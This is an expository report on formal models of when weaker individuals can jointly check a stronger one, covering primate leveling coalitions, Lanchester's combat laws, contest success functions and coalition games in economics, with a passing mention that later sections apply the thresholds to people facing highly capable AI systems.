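# Formal models of when coalitions can check a stronger individual

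## The question the models answer

Formal models of coalitions describe a group in which one individual is stronger than any other and takes most of what they all compete for. Several weaker members want a share, but none can get it alone. *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) describes how male East African baboons past their prime, usually two at a time, gang up on a high-ranking male who is guarding a fertile female. In international politics, states similarly ally against any state that threatens to dominate the rest, which is called the balance of power.

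The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made this situation central to his account of human equality in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). He argued that foraging bands stayed egalitarian because followers jointly dominated anyone who tried to assert too much authority. In a later book, *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he wrote that "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong" and that they must keep doing so if they want to remain equals.

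Boehm argued from ethnography and from watching wild chimpanzees, which left open how strong a would-be dominant can be before joint control fails, how many others have to join, and how much they can lose by joining. Modellers took up these quantitative questions, some of them explicitly with Boehm's foragers in mind. Pandit and van Schaik concluded that large human coalitions might need no special human faculties, such as the hunting weapons and moral communities that Boehm had thought pivotal. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*, simulated a transition from ape-like hierarchy to equality. Models like these can test whether and when joint control of the strong could work, but they can't show that it actually did.

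### Three conditions

Van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004), in *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, supply two of the terms. A coalition is feasible if it is strong enough to defeat its target. It is profitable if every member does better by joining than by staying out, after costs, which for a primate include injury, energy, stress and the effort of keeping allies close. Their own definition of profitable is slightly looser, requiring that one member gain and the others at least recover their costs. They calculate profit assuming the coalition succeeds, so a coalition can count as profitable even if it has no chance of winning.

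The remaining condition is that the coalition be stable, meaning it does not break up or turn on its own members after it forms or wins. Economists and political scientists have done most of the work on this condition.

A small example shows how the conditions differ. One strong individual holds a store of food worth 12 units, and four weaker ones have nothing. Each weak individual has a strength of 1, and the holder has a strength of 3. Strengths add, and the stronger side always wins, with ties going to the holder. If attacked, the holder inflicts 8 units' worth of injury, spread equally over the attackers, before it gives up and leaves for good. Those who fought share the food equally.

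All four attack, 4 against 3, and win. Each gets 3 units of food for 2 units of injury. That is 1 unit better than staying out, since the other three could not have won without the fourth. Afterwards three of them could drive out the fourth and raise their own shares from 3 units to 4. If that second fight costs each of them 2 units, they are better off leaving things as they are. So the coalition is feasible, profitable and stable, and changing one number at a time spoils one condition at a time:

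| What changes | Strength of the four against the holder | Net gain to each member if they win | Net gain to each of three from expelling the fourth | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 against 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | None |
| The holder's strength is 5 | 4 against 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Feasible |
| The holder inflicts 16 units of injury | 4 against 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Profitable |
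| Expelling a member costs each attacker 0.5 | 4 against 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Stable |

The first two kinds of failure also occur in the primate model. Van Schaik and colleagues find that when the top male takes nearly all the matings, lower-ranking males would gain a lot by displacing him but are too weak to do it. If males share matings fairly evenly, a few of them together could easily beat the top male, but moving up a rank brings too little benefit to justify a lasting alliance. (In the example, shrinking the food to 6 units would have the same effect as doubling the injury.) In these groups, van Schaik and colleagues expect a milder kind of coalition, which takes a share of the matings without changing the ranks.

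In the unstable case, once three members have expelled the fourth, two of them can expel the third, because 6 units is better than 4 and they lose little in the fight. Two evenly matched individuals end up with all the food, and two of the original rebels have none. A member who foresaw this might join anyway. With an even chance of being in the final pair, it can expect about 2.4 units after the victory, against the 2 units it loses in the first fight. An unstable coalition may therefore still form, and the result may be that two individuals control the food instead of one.

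Economists often model this later quarrel as a second contest, in which the winners fight each other over the prize. Bloch (2010) surveys these models in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*. Garfinkel (2002) found that allies put in less effort because each relies on the others, which makes the struggle over the resource less severe. Under reasonable conditions, this reduction in conflict is enough by itself to support stable alliances, even though the winners later fight over how to divide the resource.

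The example also assumes that the beaten holder leaves for good. In a primate group it usually stays, so the winners still face a danger from outside their coalition. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that a deposed male can join others who lost rank in the new order, and that together they can easily restore the old one.

### Notation

The strength ratio, *s*, is the strong individual's strength divided by that of one weak individual. The number of challengers, *n*, is the number of weaker individuals who actually join against the strong one, which may be much smaller than the number who want it beaten. In the example, *s* was 3 and *n* was 4. Much of the theory on animals stops at *n* = 2. Bissonnette, Perry and colleagues (2015) note in *Coalitions in theory and reality* that models of which strategy is most beneficial typically involve only three individuals. Here, as in their review,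 a coalition is a group on one side of a single conflict. An alliance is a coalition that lasts over many conflicts.

A combination rule turns the strengths of the members into the strength of the coalition. The example used the linear law, which adds the strengths, so *n* weak individuals have a combined strength of *n*. The main alternative is the square law, which gives them a combined strength of *n*². Both laws go back to Frederick Lanchester's equations for battles between armies. Against an opponent with *s* = 9, a coalition needs ten challengers under the linear law but only four under the square law.

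Nobody has directly measured which rule is right for animals. Van Schaik and colleagues chose addition because it was the simplest assumption, and they note that a proper test would require an experimenter to be able to provoke coalitionary fights in any configuration.

So far the stronger side has won every time. Most economists and some biologists give the weaker side a chance, through a contest success function: a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the strengths or efforts of all sides. The most common one is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study competition for political favours. A side's chance is its own strength divided by the total strength. Under the linear law this gives

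chance that the coalition wins = *n* / (*n* + *s*)

which for four challengers against a holder of strength 3 is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, observe, formulas of this family extend naturally to more than two sides. If the five individuals in the example all fought for themselves, the strong one would win with a chance of 3/7 and each weak one with a chance of 1/7.

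Once the example includes chance, joining the coalition is no longer worthwhile, even though the coalition is still more likely to win than lose. A member gets a quarter of the food 57 per cent of the time, which is worth about 1.7 units on average, but loses 2 units to injury whether or not the attack succeeds.

How far strength decides the outcome is itself adjustable. In Hirshleifer (1989), *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, each side's strength carries an exponent *m*:

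chance that the coalition wins = *n*^*m* / (*n*^*m* + *s*^*m*)

With *m* = 1 this is the formula above. With *m* = 3 the four challengers win about 70 per cent of the time, and with *m* = 10 about 95 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, and Hirshleifer notes that this is the assumption in Lanchester's equations. The result can also stand for each side's share of the prize instead of its chance of winning all of it.

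In the ratio form, 4 against 3 gives the same odds as 40 against 30. Hirshleifer compared it with a difference form, in which only the gap between the two sides matters, so the side with 40 is much more likely to win than the side with 4.

### Why there can be three thresholds

A threshold is the value of the strength ratio, or of another measure of inequality, at which a coalition stops being feasible, profitable or stable. These three conditions can have different thresholds.

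In the version of the example where the stronger side always wins, suppose that the holder's strength, *s*, varies and that injury grows in proportion to it. Each of four challengers suffers two-thirds of a unit of injury for every unit of *s* (2 units at *s* = 3, as before). The four can win if *s* is below 4, and joining is worthwhile if each one's injury is less than its 3 units of food, which means *s* must be below 4.5. As *s* rises, the coalition therefore becomes unable to win before its members lose their reason to join. If the food is cut from 12 units to 8, each share falls to 2 units and joining is worthwhile only when *s* is below 3. When *s* is between 3 and 4, the challengers could win but have no reason to try. An observer who saw no rebellion in such a group might easily conclude, wrongly, that the dominant individual was unbeatable.

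A weaker opponent can make a coalition less stable. For example, this happens when there are again 12 units of food, expelling a fellow member again takes only 0.5 units, and the beaten holder waits nearby, ready to return as soon as those with the food are no longer stronger than it is. If *s* is at least 3 and less than 4, the four winners need one another, because three of them could not keep the old holder out. If *s* is 2.5, three are enough, and they don't need the fourth. Leaving aside any deal between the old holder and one of the members, the coalition of four meets all three conditions only when *s* is in the first range. Bissonnette and colleagues list among the earliest models the political scientist William Riker's rule that rational players form coalitions just large enough to win. The reasoning is similar, because a member whose strength the coalition doesn't need is one more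 claimant on the prize.

Some thresholds use a measure other than *s*. Fighting ability is hard to observe, so the primate modellers work from payoffs, which a researcher can estimate from which males fathered which infants. They measure inequality by the contest potential, *b*, the fraction by which payoff falls from one rank to the next. At *b* = 1/2, if the top male gets 1, the others get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which always add up to less than 1. A leveling coalition is one whose members all rank below the target and which makes payoffs more equal. Pandit and van Schaik use payoff to stand for strength and add it up across members, so they conclude that no leveling coalition is possible when *b* is 1/2 or more.

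Some of the literature also uses "threshold" more narrowly. In *Coalition formation* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007), a threshold is the level of an individual's own strength below which the individual looks for allies.

Researchers in different fields built these models for different purposes. This report starts with the oldest, Lanchester's laws from military operations research, because every other model needs some rule for combining strengths. It then covers economists' contest games, which address when joining a coalition is worthwhile, and work by economists and political scientists on whether winners stay together. Primatologists' models of leveling coalitions follow, along with two sets of models from evolutionary biology and anthropology, one on alliances that grow out of repeated conflicts and one on why a bystander would help a victim. The later sections compare the models'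 thresholds and discuss how anyone could estimate one for people facing highly capable AI systems.

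## Lanchester's laws applied to one against many

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his equations in 1916 in a book on aircraft in war. He wanted to know how much an army gains from having more men and how much from having better ones. According to *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a Russian named Osipov independently developed similar models at about the same time. Military analysts still use the equations, and since the 1990s biologists have applied them to ants, birds, lions and chimpanzees.

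Lanchester's square law applies if the larger side can gang up on an opponent, and his linear law applies if it can't.

### The two laws

*Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) derives both laws from the rate at which each side loses fighters. Blue starts with *B*₀ fighters and Red with *R*₀, and *B* and *R* are the numbers remaining at a later time. Each Blue fighter in action removes β Reds per unit of time, and each Red fighter in action removes ρ Blues.

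Suppose first that the two sides fight in duels along a line, while any surplus fighters wait behind it. If *L* fighters on each side are in action, then

Blue's losses per unit of time = ρ*L*

Red's losses per unit of time = β*L*

*L* may change during the battle. It could be the size of the smaller side, or the number of men who fit across a mountain pass. But it is the same for both sides, so it disappears when one equation is divided by the other. Blue loses ρ/β fighters for every Red who falls, from the first minute to the last. Red therefore runs out first if

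β*B*₀ > ρ*R*₀

This is the linear law. Doubling the number of fighters does as much good as doubling their skill.

Now suppose that everyone can attack at once. Each side then loses fighters in proportion to the number of its enemies:

Blue's losses per unit of time = ρ*R*

Red's losses per unit of time = β*B*

Dividing as before gives d*B*/d*R* = ρ*R*/β*B*. The exchange of casualties now depends on the numbers, so the side that is ahead loses fewer fighters and gets further ahead. Rearranging gives β*B* d*B* = ρ*R* d*R*, and adding up the losses from the start of the battle gives

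β(*B*₀² − *B*²) = ρ(*R*₀² − *R*²)

Blue still has fighters when Red has none if β*B*₀² > ρ*R*₀², which is the square law.

*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* gives an example in which 1,000 rifles face 200 machine guns, each with 25 times the firepower of a rifle. The two sides are equally strong, even though the machine guns have five times the total firepower, because five rifles can aim at each machine gun. Each machine gun therefore lasts only a fifth as long as it would against one rifle, and does five times a rifle's damage instead of 25 times.

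Johnson and MacKay use two examples to compare the laws. In the first, Blue's fighters are 30% better and Red has 20% more of them. Blue wins under the linear law, because 1.3 is more than 1.2, but Red wins under the square law, because 1.2² is 1.44, which is more than 1.3. In the second, 100 Blues meet 100 Reds of equal skill, but the Reds arrive in two groups of 50. Under the linear law this makes no difference, and the sides wipe each other out. Under the square law Blue beats the first group with 87 fighters left (the square root of 100² − 50²) and the second with 71 left.

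MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that an army's strength is divided by *N* if it is split into *N* equal parts and the enemy fights them in turn. If *n* challengers come one by one, their strength falls from *n*² to *n*, as in the linear law. A strong individual therefore gains a great deal from fighting its challengers one at a time.

### One strong fighter

Lanchester modelled armies, which weaken as they lose men, but a single strong fighter does not weaken in this way. The following case, calculated for this reference, shows how much that difference matters.

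The strong fighter removes *a* challengers per unit of time and falls after taking *H* blows. Each challenger lands one blow per unit of time and falls to one blow. A fighter can be strong by attacking quickly, withstanding many blows, or both. Strength depends on the product *aH*, which is 1 for an ordinary challenger and so serves as the strength ratio, *s*.

If the challengers come one at a time, each lasts 1/*a* units of time and lands 1/*a* blows. All *n* of them together land *n*/*a*, and the strong fighter survives if *H* is larger than that:

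*aH* > *n*

If they all attack at once, *n* challengers are landing blows until the first one falls, then *n* − 1 until the second falls, and so on. The total is (*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1)/*a*, so the strong fighter now needs

*aH* > *n*(*n* + 1)/2

Against ten challengers, the stronger individual needs a strength above 10 in the first case and above 55 in the second. The second formula is a special case of a result in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) for fights in which each party keeps its full firepower until it is destroyed.

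The square law would have given 100 instead of 55, because under that law a half-destroyed army kills at half its original rate, whereas this fighter removes challengers at full speed until it drops. Let *h* be the fraction of the strong fighter's endurance that remains and *x* the number of challengers still standing, treated as continuous. The challengers reduce *h* at the rate *x*/*H*. If the strong fighter weakened in step with its injuries, it would remove challengers at the rate *ah*, and the same steps as before would give *aH* > *n*² as the condition for it to win. If it removes them at the constant rate *a*, it wins if *aH* > *n*²/2. The exact formula has an extra *n*/2 because it treats the challengers as whole individuals, who also fight at full strength until they fall.

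Injury and fatigue slow real fighters, though probably not in exact proportion, so a realistic figure should lie between the two. In either case, doubling the number of challengers roughly quadruples the strength needed to beat them.

*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* describes Deitchman's (1962) model of ambushes, which has a similar factor of one half. The ambushers aim at visible targets, while their victims fire blindly into an area and hit less often as fewer ambushers remain. In one example, ten hidden fighters, each a thousand times as effective as an opponent who can't see them, defeat 100 opponents and lose five fighters.

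The challengers so far have been identical. When they differ, the strong fighter's choice of target also matters. For example, it might face two opponents, one landing three blows per unit of time and the other landing one, and remove one opponent per unit of time. If it removes the more dangerous opponent first, it takes 4 blows and then 1, for a total of 5. In the other order it takes 4 and then 3, for a total of 7. MacKay (2018), in *Lanchester models of mixed & multilateral fights*, gives the best policy under the square law. The strong fighter multiplies the harm each type of opponent does by the speed at which it can remove that type, then attacks the type with the highest product until none are left. A coalition that depends on one or two formidable members is therefore weaker than it looks if the strong fighter can reach them easily.

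### When only a few can reach the target

Ten people can't all punch the same person at once. Johnson and MacKay suggest that in unarmed hand-to-hand fighting, perhaps three or four attackers at most can fight one victim at the same time.

If only three of the ten challengers can reach the strong fighter at once, three blows land per unit of time until eight challengers have fallen. Two blows then land per unit of time until the ninth falls, and one until the last falls. In units of 1/*a*, the total is 8 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 27 blows, so the strong fighter needs a strength above 27 instead of 55. For any group of three or more, the total is 3*n* − 3. Each challenger beyond the third only replaces someone who falls, so the group's strength again grows linearly with its size.

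| Challengers | Strength needed to beat them one at a time | Three at a time | All at once | Square law for armies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 27 | 55 | 100 |
| 30 | 30 | 87 | 465 | 900 |
| 100 | 100 | 297 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

Crowding hardly matters for a very small group, but it makes about a seventeenfold difference for 100 challengers. A fighter with a strength of 50 loses to 51 challengers who attack one at a time, 18 who attack three at a time, or 10 who can all attack together.

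Ranged weapons relax the limit. Johnson and MacKay cite an ethnographer's account of the Mae Enga of New Guinea, in which an alert man can dodge a single arrow from a few dozen yards away, but is in danger when many arrows are in the air at once.

Ranged weapons don't entirely remove the limit, however. In August 1867 about a thousand Sioux attacked a US Army outpost in Wyoming, where 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians had taken cover behind a ring of wagons. Johnson and MacKay say the Sioux charged up a narrow ravine, so that the men in front blocked the arrows of those behind. Several soldiers could fire at each man who reached the front, and after some hours the Sioux withdrew. The soldiers also had new breech-loading rifles, so crowding alone may not explain the outcome.

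MacKay (2005) describes a similar situation without a ravine, in which a few technologically superior units face a huge number of weaker ones. The superior side has so many targets that its kill rate rises with the number of enemies, but the weaker side can't turn its numbers into an advantage. The superior side then wins at least the early stages if it would win under the linear law, even where the square law predicts its defeat.

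### The risk to each member

A coalition strong enough to win may still fail to form because nobody wants to get hurt. The two laws have very different implications here. Johnson and MacKay consider a side that outnumbers equally skilled opponents by *k* to 1 and fights until it has killed them all. The chance that any one of its members dies is

linear law: 1/*k*

square law: 1 − √(1 − 1/*k*²), or roughly 1/(2*k*²)

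Under the linear law, each opponent kills one member of the winning side before dying, so the winners lose as many members as they had opponents. Under the square law, the fraction of the winning side that survives is √(1 − 1/*k*²), where *k* is the ratio of its initial numbers to its opponents'. If the winners outnumber their opponents three to one, each member's chance of dying is 1 in 3 under the linear law and about 1 in 18 under the square law.

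Under the square law, extra attackers therefore reduce the total number of deaths on their side and spread the remaining risk over more people. Against ten opponents, 20 attackers lose between two and three people, while 100 attackers lose about half a person on average. Under the linear law, ten attackers die in either case, so extra attackers only spread the risk. Johnson and MacKay argue that the square law makes it much easier to solve the collective action problem in fighting, where each person would prefer that others took the risk.

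Larger coalitions also lose fewer members against a single strong fighter. In the model where all the challengers can attack at once, six challengers all fall to a fighter with a strength of 26. Seven win but lose five, ten win and lose two, fifteen win and lose one, and 27 win without losing anyone. Joining is therefore extremely dangerous for the first few volunteers but almost safe for the twentieth. Each potential member would be willing to join if it were sure that enough others would, so the difficulty is getting the coalition started.

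If only three can attack at a time, this advantage largely disappears. Coalitions of fifteen and thirty each lose eight members before they win. A larger coalition still lowers the risk to each member, as under the linear law, but it no longer reduces the total harm. The average risk can also hide large differences between members. Johnson and MacKay mention that an unarmed crowd is unlikely to rush a few soldiers with rifles, because each person can see the danger of leading the attack.

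The primatologist Richard Wrangham's imbalance-of-power hypothesis is that chimpanzees, humans and some social carnivores kill members of rival groups mainly when the attackers heavily outnumber their victims, because killing then carries little risk for them. Johnson and MacKay think the square law strengthens his case, since it implies that the attackers' risk falls faster than their numerical advantage rises.

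Field observations fit the hypothesis fairly well. When chimpanzee groups of about equal size meet, they scream and charge but seldom injure one another badly. In raids, several chimpanzees move quietly into a neighbouring territory and attack anyone they find alone. One attacker often holds the victim down while the others bite and hit it. In the model, holding the victim down reduces *a*, the rate at which it can remove its attackers, and also exposes it to more blows. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that at the Taï and Ngogo study sites, patrols that advanced on intruders tended to be larger and include more adult males than patrols that retreated. Researchers found 155 wolves dead in Yellowstone National Park between 1998 and 2010. Other wolves had killed 58 of them, typically when one side had an overwhelming advantage.

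These victims were isolated, and nothing suggests that they were unusually strong. The observations support the idea that attackers wait until the odds are good, but they provide little evidence of how many attackers would be needed to offset a large difference in individual strength.

### Evidence from animals

In the best-known test with animals, researchers played a recording of a single unfamiliar male's long-distance call to parties of wild chimpanzees, and only parties with at least three adult males approached. Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002), in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, compared data from a series of these playback experiments with a model based on the square law and found that the model predicted the chimpanzees' willingness to enter a contest. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* puts the threshold from this work at 1.5 chimpanzees to one opponent, which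 would be a ratio of 2.25 to 1 in square-law strength.

The experiments are evidence about how chimpanzees judge a fight in advance, and their judgment may well reflect the outcomes of real fights over many generations. But a simple habit of approaching in threes would also explain the most striking result. The experiments didn't measure who would have won or how many would have been hurt.

The early studies of ants have a similar weakness. Army ants attack in large numbers with workers smaller than their prey, and leaf-cutting ants send small workers instead of large soldiers to territorial battles. Species with small workers compete better in open spaces than in narrow ones. This is what one would expect if ants that can gang up do better with numbers than with size. Some slave-making ants, which are heavily outnumbered by defenders, release chemicals that break up the defence and turn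 the battle into a series of duels. The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge interpreted this as a linear-law strategy.

In *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) objected that, to their knowledge, nobody had checked whether the equations correctly predicted casualties in any nonhuman animal. They proposed testing this directly by setting ants from two colonies against each other in different ratios, counting the dead, and finding the exponent that fits. Johnson and MacKay cite Plowes and Adams (2005) among the studies in which the linear law sometimes fitted animals better than the square law.

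Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons also doubted that the equations suited animals in the first place. A rifle is no use for stopping bullets, so Lanchester assumed that a soldier's skill protects him only by killing enemies sooner. But an animal with greater size and strength is better at defending itself as well as at attacking. They therefore gave numbers an exponent θ and skill an exponent λ. The smaller side wins if

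its advantage in skill > (its disadvantage in numbers)^(θ/λ)

In the square law, the exponent on numbers (θ) is 2 and the exponent on individual skill (λ) is 1. In the linear law, both are 1. When skill protects a fighter as much as it harms the enemy, λ is 2. A model of crowding uses a killing rate that rises with the numerical advantage but levels off. In one version, the rate reaches half its maximum when the attackers outnumber their opponents three to one.

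Suppose a group is outnumbered four to one. Their formulas imply that, to win, its members must be more than 16 times as skilled as their opponents under the square law and more than 4 times as skilled under the linear law. With this version of crowding, the threshold is 7.4 times, or 2.7 times if skill also protects them. Skill could therefore matter more than numbers even when animals gang up.

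The one-against-many calculation already includes this effect, because strength is the product of *a* and *H*. A fighter twice as good as a challenger at both attacking and withstanding blows has a strength of 4. To beat ten challengers who all attack at once, it needs to be about 7.4 times as good at each, since 7.4 squared is about 55. If only three of them can reach it at a time, 5.2 times is enough. A seemingly modest advantage in each respect may therefore hold off a large coalition, and an observer who measured only one would underestimate the strong individual.

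### Evidence from war

Data from human battles give the square law little support. An early analysis of the battle of Iwo Jima seemed to confirm it, but Johnson and MacKay report that later work on land, air and mixed battles more often found results close to the linear law.

MacKay (2005) describes attempts to use battle data to choose between the square and linear laws. In a general model by Jerome Bracken, a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power *p* and on its own numbers raised to a power *q*. Fighting strength then grows with numbers to the power 1 + *p* − *q*, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles gave *p* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.75, and so an exponent of 0.7, which would make numbers matter even less than under the linear law. But the exponents vary so much between battles, and with how the forces are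 counted, that MacKay considers the model of little use for predicting any particular battle.

Another pattern in the historical data conflicts with both laws. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites a finding that attackers' casualties are proportional to their numerical advantage raised to the power 0.685. With three times as many attackers against the same defenders, casualties would roughly double, but each attacker's risk would fall by only about 30%.

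There are reasons not to treat these figures as conclusive about small coalitions. MacKay points out that people rarely collect accurate data during the confused slaughter the square law describes, and that good records tend to come from series of small engagements. Outnumbered armies can also reduce their disadvantage by choosing narrow ground, standing shoulder to shoulder, or scattering and hiding. Johnson and MacKay argue that 3 against 1 therefore differs from 300 against 100, because a lone victim has nobody to stand back to back with. Their argument is plausible, but their evidence comes mostly from descriptions of raids, without measured casualty rates.

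Another problem, raised by the military analyst Joshua Epstein, is that both sides in Lanchester's equations fight to the death and never withdraw to cut their losses. Most fights within an animal group end when one side gives way. A strong individual that can escape can also come back later, when its challengers have dispersed.

The square law is therefore a poor general rule for combining strengths, and the linear law probably understates what two or three attackers can do against one. For unarmed fighters, a reasonable guess is that the first few challengers add strength more than in proportion to their number, and later ones add much less.

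### Three or more sides

We have assumed so far that the weaker individuals are all on one side. Kress and colleagues dropped this assumption and studied a war among any number of parties, each of which continually decides how to divide its fire among the others. Each party wants to finish with as many survivors as possible or, if it can't win, to leave its enemies with as few as possible.

Either one party is strong enough to defeat all the others combined and does so, or no party is that strong and they all destroy one another. Under the square law, when every party kills at the same rate, one party dominates exactly when it has more fighters than all the others combined.

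The parties can hold back the strongest without an agreement. As one of them approaches the point of dominance, each of the others has its own reason to turn more fire on it, which moves it away from that point. A small mistake or a few reinforcements don't change the result unless they make one party dominant. Kress and colleagues also consider temporary alliances. With three parties left, two could join to eliminate the third, but the third's best reply is to aim its remaining fire so that the two allies end up evenly matched and destroy each other afterwards. They think such alliances are nearly impossible in practice at that stage, because a slight error would leave one ally dominant.

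They applied the model to the civil war in Syria and speculated that fighting would continue until all sides were exhausted, unless there was a political settlement or an outside power made one side dominant. They saw Russia's intervention in support of the Assad government as a sign that the latter might happen.

This bleak result depends on what the parties want. In a truel, a duel with three people, each usually aims to survive, and the weakest often does surprisingly well. MacKay (2018) gives an example in which three marksmen hit their target with probabilities of 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5. A randomly chosen survivor takes each shot, aiming at the most accurate opponent. The best shot has an 8/27 chance of surviving, the second best 9/27 and the worst 10/27.

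Kress and colleagues find something similar in their own model when each of three parties has the more defensive aim of reducing its own casualty rate as fast as it can. The two strongest then tend to fight each other and leave the weakest alone. The two weaker parties can also settle into a stable pattern of fighting each other while neither attacks the strongest, but only if their individual kill rates add up to more than the strongest party's. If the strongest party's kill rate exceeds that sum, at least one of the others always attacks it.

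## Contest games: when joining pays

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow asked which two members of a group of three would combine against the third. His answer depended only on their strengths. He assumed that allies' strengths add, that a stronger member can control a weaker one, and that everyone would rather control two others than one. He left out what members give up by fighting and how they divide a prize, which are the main concerns of later models.

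In *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, Shenoy (1978) restates the theory as a game for any number of players. A member of a winning coalition controls everyone outside it and every weaker member inside it. Each member's share of power is the number of players it controls, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Suppose A has strength 3, and B and C each have strength 2. If B joins A, together they control C, but A also controls B, so A has two-thirds of the power and B has one-third. If B joins C, they control A as equals, and each has half. C faces the same choice as B, so B and C combine. If A's strength were 5, A would control B and C even if they joined forces. With two weak members of strength 1, Caplow's threshold is therefore *s* = 2, their combined strength.

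| Strengths | Example | Coalitions Caplow expected |
|---|---|---|
| A is strongest but weaker than B + C, and B = C | 3, 2, 2 | B with C |
| A is strongest but weaker than B + C, and B > C | 4, 3, 2 | B with C, or A with C |
| A = B + C | 2, 1, 1 | A with B, or A with C |
| A > B + C | 3, 1, 1 | None |

Two weaker members, B and C, can control a stronger one, A, only if their combined strength exceeds A's, but even then they might not join forces. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, B gets two-thirds of the power by joining C and only one-third by joining A. C gets one-third with either of them, so it has no reason to prefer B. The weakest member may therefore help the strongest instead of opposing it.

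### The partner everyone needs

When A is exactly as strong as B and C combined, B and C can together block A but cannot control it. Every winning coalition must include A, so A is a veto player.

A veto player has a great advantage in bargaining. Suppose A is the veto player and can win 12 units of food with either B or C. If A offers B 4 units, C would get nothing, so C offers to join for 3. B then offers to join for 2, and the bidding continues until A keeps almost everything. Bissonnette and colleagues describe how the primatologist Ronald Noë used a veto game in 1990 to explain which adult males formed coalitions in a group of wild baboons. The strong player can claim most of the gains without negotiating, by playing the others off against each other. Observers have described similar behaviour in captive and wild chimpanzees.

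An individual can be a veto player without being the strongest in the group. If the holder of the food has a strength of 3 and the challengers have strengths of 2.5, 1 and 1, no coalition can win without the strongest challenger. The two weakest may then get too little from a victory to make up for their injuries. If they join, the strongest challenger may replace the holder as the dominant individual.

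Game theorists designed the veto game for players who can make agreements. Bissonnette and colleagues point out that it is unclear how animals could negotiate without language or enforce a bargain. They give this as part of the reason biologists have rarely applied this kind of game to nonhuman animals.

### Animals that might lose

In Caplow's triads everyone knows who would win, but Bissonnette and colleagues describe a model by Stamatopoulos and others (2009) in which three individuals compete for a resource and the stronger side may lose. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. The contest success function has the difference form, which means that each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths. Winners divide the resource in proportion to their individual strengths, and fighting itself does not reduce anyone's payoff.

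If the strongest individual is strong enough compared with the other two, those two should combine against it. If the two strongest are fairly close in strength to the weakest, the two strongest should combine against the weakest. In all other cases, the strongest and the weakest should combine against the middle one.

In the model, two weaker individuals would attack a target of any strength, presumably because they lose nothing by failing. Real animals seem much more cautious. According to Bissonnette and colleagues, the most common coalitions between unrelated members of a group are those in which both allies outrank their target.

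Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt assume that seeking a coalition reduces an individual's fitness, whether or not it finds a partner. They look for evolutionarily stable strength thresholds, meaning that no individual would gain by using a different threshold when everyone else uses these. If the reduction in fitness is too large, everyone fights alone. If it is small enough, all three individuals may seek allies and form a coalition of three, which has no opponent. Two combine against one only when the reduction is between these levels, and the weaker individuals seek allies but the strongest does not.

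Large differences in strength make this middle case more likely. So does antergy, which is when a coalition is weaker than the sum of its members. This is probably because antergy makes allies less useful, and the strongest individual, who has the best chance alone, is the first to be discouraged from joining a coalition. That leaves the other two to combine. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt consider antergy typical of primate alliances.

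### An alliance that must share its prize

Economists found a more basic problem, which the economist Kai Konrad calls the paradox of alliance formation. Bloch gives a short proof for three players with fixed strengths, using the ratio form of the contest success function. If players 1 and 2 form an alliance and win, they then fight each other for the prize under the same rule. Player 1's chance of ending up with the prize is

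(*y*₁ + *y*₂)/(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) × *y*₁/(*y*₁ + *y*₂) = *y*₁/(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the three strengths. This is the same chance that player 1 would have had by fighting alone. The alliance makes it likelier that player 1 survives the first fight, but the second fight exactly cancels this advantage.

Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, shows that two of three players will ally if and only if the contest success function has increasing returns, so that combined strengths count for more than separate ones. In Hirshleifer's formula, which raises each side's strength to the power *m*, returns are increasing when *m* is greater than 1. Alliances that form tend to unite the two weaker players against the strongest.

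Bloch gives an example by Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang in which three players have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The exponent is 2, so chances of winning are proportional to the square of strength. If all three fight for themselves, their chances are 55, 38 and 6 per cent. If the two weaker players ally, their joint strength is 0.7 and they beat the strongest 58 per cent of the time. If they win, they fight each other, so their overall chances are 50 and 8 per cent, while the strongest player's chance falls to 42 per cent. The alliance raises both allies' chances by the same proportion, about 29 per cent.

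Tan and Wang also studied four players of different strengths. If the strongest player is stronger than the two weakest combined, the other three ally against it. If they win, the two weakest ally against the third. If the strongest player is weaker than the two weakest combined, the four split into two pairs. So when the three weaker players are nearly equal in strength, they unite against the strongest only if *s* is above about 2, whereas in Caplow's triads the weak stop combining when *s* rises above 2.

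### When allies choose how hard to fight

So far strength has been fixed, but allies can usually decide how much effort to put in. *Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics 2002) models three players who each choose an effort *r*, which reduces the player's payoff by *r*²/2. A player's chance of winning is its strength times its effort, divided by the sum of these products for all the players. Two players may fight the third together, but they can't make a binding agreement about effort, and if they win, they fight each other for a prize of 1.

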